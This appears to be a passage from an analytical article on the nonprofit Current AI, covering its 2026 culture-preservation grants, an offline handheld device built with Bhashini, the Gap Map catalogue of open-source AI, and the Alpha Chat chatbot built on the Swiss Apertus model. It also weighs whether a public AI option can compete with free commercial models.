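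Openness does more to spread control over the use of AI than over its development. The clinic could move an open model from one cloud company to another, or run a small one on its own machine, so no single supplier could dictate terms to it. However, the clinic still could not train the next leading model.

The distinction matters more now that Current AI wants to offer a public option. Current AI pays for a dataset once, but it would pay for a free chatbot every time someone used it. If each user cost $1 a month, ten million users would cost $120 million a year, and the whole $400 million would last three years and four months, with nothing left for grants. The web is an imperfect model because its inventors gave away a standard and left each website's owner to pay for a server. Running small models on people's own phones would avoid much of the cost, and using public supercomputers could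 cover some of the rest.

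## What Current AI has funded and built

By December 2026, under Bdeir's "fund, build, bridge" strategy, Current AI had made one known round of grants, shown a handheld device, launched a chatbot and published the Gap Map, a catalogue of open-source AI.

### The first grants

Current AI's Culture Preservation grant programme, which funds AI that preserves and enriches cultures, grew out of Bdeir's attempt to make a dinner invitation. In the interview that Graham published, she recalled asking an image generator for a flyer for an iftar, the meal that ends each day's fast in Ramadan. The picture had small, nearly empty plates, orange hummus and no water, for guests who would have fasted all day. She spent about a day trying to find out why, and came to blame the training images, many of which show the Arab world as Western colonisers imagined it. Current AI set up the programme after she joined.

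The $3.2 million that Current AI gave out in June 2026 almost certainly came from this programme. The Next Web described the payments as first grants without naming a programme. An anonymous user of the social network Nostr, Toro (2026), dated the announcement to 19 June and described $3.2 million in pilot grants for cultural preservation in sub-Saharan Africa, the Arab region and the Brazilian Amazon. The post is a weak source, but the amount, month and regions match.

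The four recipients' projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous Amazonian data within the territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. The Next Web did not name the recipients or say how they split the money. The African-language grant probably went to the Masakhane Research Foundation in Kilifi, Kenya, which develops language models and tools for speakers of African languages. Another possible recipient is the Institute for Worldmaking, a cultural research lab for the Arab world. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Institute for Worldmaking (IWM)*, the institute runs a public database that traces how major institutions acquire, describe or leave out futurist work by Arab artists. An audit of an image generator could similarly examine how it depicts or leaves out iftar tables.

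An equal split would give each organisation $800,000. Spread over 50 languages, that is $16,000 each, which might pay for a modest set of recordings but would leave the languages far behind English.

Other funders have spent much more on similar work. In September 2025 the Gates Foundation committed $4,998,785 to Masakhane over 40 months, according to its grant record, *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025). That grant is more than one and a half times the size of Current AI's whole round. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the maker of ChatGPT, announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits in *Supporting Communities* (2026). Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund, awarded $8 million to its first 12 grantees, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The OpenAI Foundation's grants average about $307,000 per recipient and Humanity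 AI's about $667,000. Current AI's average grant is larger than both, but it has made very few grants.

Bdeir rejects the complaint that $3.2 million is too little to matter. "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm," she said. This is a fair point for languages with a few thousand speakers, who may want a good archive of recordings more than a chatbot. But at an event in Delhi in February 2026, she had said that Current AI exists because the dominant companies are so large that an alternative must be equally ambitious. These were pilot grants, and a new funder should find out what works before it spends more. That is a better defence of their size, though it will weaken if the next round is just as small.

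It is also unclear how other groups can apply. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, found no open calls, eligibility rules or grant sizes on Current AI's site, and advised applicants to contact Current AI directly. This favours organisations that already know people in the field over those that probably don't, such as a small language group in the Amazon.

The grants leave open the hard problem of who owns the data, which Bdeir admits none of the grantees has fully solved. Offline tools can stop outsiders from copying a community's recordings, but they don't settle who inside the community can decide to share them. The projects are also in tension, because the grantee will have to publish the African datasets if they are to help many developers, while the Amazonian tools exist to keep data from leaving. Both choices can be right for the people concerned, so Current AI will need to let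 communities refuse to share their data, even though openness is one of its main aims.

Sharing local knowledge also has benefits. A speaker from the Indian government told the Delhi audience about a young tribal woman in Jharkhand who was labelling data for AI training. She recognised that an insect expected to be labelled harmful was good for plants. A model trained on the wrong label might advise farmers to kill the insect, so her knowledge made the data more accurate and more representative of India.

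### The handheld device

Current AI's first product with a partner was a small offline computer that answers spoken questions. It built the device with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, and showed a prototype on 20 February 2026 at the AI summit in Delhi. In its invitation, *Making AI for everyone*, Current AI described the device as a platform communities could use to create their own AI tools.

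The team demonstrated an application for people with impaired vision. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026) makes it possible to follow the process. Suppose a blind man holds up a medicine box and asks in Hindi what it is:

1. The device photographs the box and records his question.
2. A speech recognition model turns the recording into Hindi text.
3. A translation model turns the Hindi text into English.
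4. A language model reads the English question together with the photograph and writes an answer in English.
5. The translation model turns the answer into Hindi, and a speech model reads it aloud.

All of this happens on the device, so he needs no internet connection and nobody else receives his question or his photograph.

Models have to recognise the speech, translate it, generate an answer, translate the answer back and speak it, and a mistake at any of these five steps can spoil the result. If each step were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, the final answer would be correct only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). That may be good enough for identifying a chocolate bar, but not for identifying a medicine.

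Routing every question through English also limits what the device can do for cultural preservation. Amitabh Nag, Bhashini's chief executive, noted that Bengali speakers use the word for "eat" where English speakers would say "drink". A translation model can learn that difference. But if the language model that answers the question was trained on mainly Western pictures and English text about iftar, translating its answer into good Arabic will not add details it missed, such as the water on the table.

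The team asked the device questions in Hindi and English. The English question was "What is on this table?", and the device correctly named Twix, Milky Way and KitKat wrappers. Only the Hindi questions tested the translation steps. Andrew Tergis, Current AI's lead engineer, said the application used Bhashini's models for more than 22 languages. This is plausible, since Bhashini already had about 250 models and handled some 15 million requests a day on its servers. But a good result in Hindi is weak evidence that the device would work well in a much smaller language. Nag said Bhashini had lacked digital text for its models and had sent people to create some with translators, but the data was still deficient.

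Bhashini's engineers fitted the models on the device by quantising them, or storing their numbers less precisely to save memory. Shailendra Pal Singh, who led that work, said that quantisation usually reduces accuracy but that his team had avoided any loss. He gave no test figures. Getting four models to work together on a handheld device in five or six weeks was still an achievement. Much of the credit belongs to Bhashini, which supplied the language models, while Current AI's team contributed the device and the software to connect everything.

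Bdeir promised in Delhi to release the results of such collaborations as public goods. The Next Web, which calls the device Suno Sutra, reported in July that it was open-source and that others could build on it, but did not specify a licence or say where to find the designs. Anyone building on the device would need circuit diagrams, case designs and software, with permission to change and sell them. The prototype used Nvidia's proprietary Jetson processor, though Tergis said that the software did not depend on it and that the team had worked on supporting other processors.

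He also wanted people to be able to run any model they liked. This could be the device's most useful feature, because a school and a farmers' cooperative need different applications. To encourage such uses, Bhashini committed $110,000 to a competition for developers.

### The Gap Map

Anyone who wants to build an AI product from open parts must first find out which parts exist. Current AI published the first version of its Gap Map, numbered 0.1, on about 1 July 2026 to help with this. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Open Source AI Gap Map*, summarised its contents:

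| Type of product described in depth | Number |
|---|---|
| Software tools and libraries | 266 |
| Models | 85 |
| Datasets | 50 |
| Hardware projects | 20 |
| Total | 421 |

The products come from 228 organisations. Current AI sorted them into 14 categories in three layers: model components, infrastructure, and the product the user sees. It scores each product on openness, capability and adoption. About 24,400 other items are uncategorised and get no score until someone has researched them and cited evidence. The rule is sensible, since automatic scores based on download counts, for example, would mostly reward popularity. But it means Current AI had examined only about 1.7% of the items in its catalogue.

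In principle, the map shows a gap wherever no product in a category does well on all three scores. If a capable speech model has a restrictive licence, that would be a reason to fund an open one. An excellent open model with no users might need better documentation instead.

Only 20 of the 421 projects are hardware projects, which looks like a gap and fits Bdeir's view that AI hardware needs to be more open. But the small number could also reflect where Current AI looked. Willison found that the items it was tracking included 16,185 repositories from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and software is much easier to find there than hardware.

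Willison was more excited about the underlying data than the map itself. Current AI released the data and the scripts used to collect it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse them for almost any purpose. Other researchers can correct an entry or add the missing safety score. This makes the dataset the clearest example so far of "bridge", the part of the strategy that connects separate projects, though its value depends on whether Current AI keeps it up to date.

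### Alpha Chat

Current AI launched AI Potluck in Geneva in July 2026, about a week after the map. The name refers to a shared meal to which each guest brings a dish. Ten organisations contributed to the first result, an experimental chatbot called Alpha Chat, which took seven weeks to build.

The Next Web named three of the ten: Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab. Hugging Face was one of the launch supporters of Current AI, whose chief executive, Bdeir, had worked at Mozilla and studied at the Media Lab. Such ties help a lot when a team has seven weeks, but it will be harder to attract contributors who don't know Bdeir.

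The contributions included a model, safety tools and computing power, but The Next Web did not say which organisation provided each one. The model is Apertus, which the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. According to EPFL, Current AI chose Apertus after an independent evaluation of open-weight models, though EPFL did not name the evaluator. The criteria were provenance, openness, governance and multilingual ability.

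That list does not include general ability. Current AI seems to have looked for the model that best fitted its principles and accepted whatever quality of answers it gave. This is reasonable for a demonstration but riskier for a public option, because most people choose a chatbot for its answers.

Alpha Chat is designed differently from most commercial chatbots. It does not present itself as a person or encourage people to keep chatting, and it shows users how much time and energy they have used. A separate view shows each software tool as the chatbot uses it, such as a web search, but does not show why the model chose one sentence over another.

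Users can also delete all their data with one click. Deletion offers less privacy than the Delhi device, which does not need to send data anywhere. If Alpha Chat runs on a partner's servers, as the donated computing power suggests, users must trust the operator to delete everything and not to copy it first. EPFL has said that it does not run the chatbot or manage users' data, so Current AI and its project partners are responsible for both.

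### What Apertus offers

Apertus is a fully open model licensed for commercial use, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. The European Open Source AI Index's *Apertus* describes it as covering more than 1,000 languages.

A model trained on many languages may not answer well in all of them. It may have seen only a few thousand sentences of a language, enough to recognise it but not to explain a tax form. To find out how well Apertus does in each language, native speakers would need to mark its answers and its rivals' answers to the same questions.

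There are reasons to expect Apertus to trail the best models on general tasks. It came out in September 2025, ten months before Alpha Chat, which is a long time in AI. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters (the numbers set in training), while many of the strongest open-weight models have several hundred billion. Its developers also limited their training data in ways that less open rivals can avoid, since a company that keeps its data secret can use texts it could never publish.

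Apertus now has a newer version, 1.5. Hack Apertus, a Swiss series of programming events that runs until May 2027, offers it in the same two sizes, along with a model that handles more than text. To download the weights, developers have to log in to Hugging Face and accept conditions. This falls slightly short of how Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, had described Apertus, as a model that people can build on "without asking permission". EPFL did not specify which version Alpha Chat uses.

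EPFL and The Next Web gave no user numbers or test scores in their coverage of Alpha Chat. The partners connected open components into a working chatbot in seven weeks. To show that it is useful, Current AI would have to report how many people return after a month and how often they prefer its answers to those of a free commercial chatbot.

### Version 0.2, Sakana AI and the rest of the plan

The project has since released a second version of its chatbot, 0.2, which it introduced in AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* with the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules." The slogan suggests that the project is moving towards letting users adapt the system, which would suit communities better than one chatbot for everyone.

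Alpha Chat was the first milestone in AI Potluck's 12-month plan. The plan runs from late May 2026 to late May 2027 if it includes the seven weeks of building, or until July 2027 if it started at the launch. The project was therefore about halfway through in early December 2026, and its low version number is no cause for concern.

Using only open-source components will be the difficult part. The Next Web described the goal as an open stack from chips to apps, but open chips that could serve a large model to many users hardly exist, and designing one would take years and a great deal of money. By mid-2027, Current AI could realistically have open software running on proprietary chips, which would still be useful if Current AI describes it accurately.

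Current AI plans to build a shared open stack with Sakana AI that would both support Japanese and serve communities in the Global South, which are very different tasks. Japanese has more than 100 million speakers and a rich technology industry, so companies already have a strong commercial reason to support it. Japan's motive is probably closer to the one Tisné describes, in which countries want to depend less on the United States and China. The partnership could benefit smaller languages if Sakana AI's engineers develop methods that work with little data, but if they concentrate on Japanese, Current AI will have supported work that the Japanese market could have paid for.

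### Why build this when companies give models away?

Companies already offer strong models for free, and The Next Web considered it an open question whether a nonprofit can build better ones. A developer who only wants good answers can download a Chinese open-weight model and has little reason to choose Apertus.

Current AI has not trained a large model of its own, so it can use free models made by others. The Delhi device is supposed to let its owner choose the model. Alpha Chat could offer the same choice, with Apertus for people who care most about where the training data came from and a stronger model for those who care most about the quality of the answers.

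Supporters of public AI also doubt that companies will keep releasing free models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that open source has always served companies' strategic goals as well as ideals of freedom, and that public institutions are needed to keep models accessible and sustainable. If companies stopped, people could keep the old models but would not get new ones. A public model would insure against this, and would be worth funding even if it were somewhat worse than companies' models, as long as someone kept it good enough to use.

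Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) goes further and treats a public alternative to corporate AI as essential for AI to benefit democracy. Both arguments offer more direct support for funding models like Apertus than for funding a new chatbot. Switzerland already pays for Apertus, and other governments could do the same without Current AI.

Alpha Chat's more serious competition comes from free chatbots. Most people will never download a model, but they can open ChatGPT and use it without paying. A company could also copy Alpha Chat's delete button in a week. It would have less reason to copy the display of time spent, because a company that profits from heavy use gains little by discouraging it. A nonprofit can discourage heavy use, but it needs enough users for the difference to matter.

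The objection is weakest for small languages. Bdeir acknowledges that companies build multilingual models to expand their markets, but a language whose speakers have little money offers them a poor return. If a grantee publishes good recordings in such a language, a developer can use them to improve the best free model available, then repeat the work when a better one appears. Current AI's datasets could therefore become more useful as companies release stronger models, while its chatbot would face stiffer competition.
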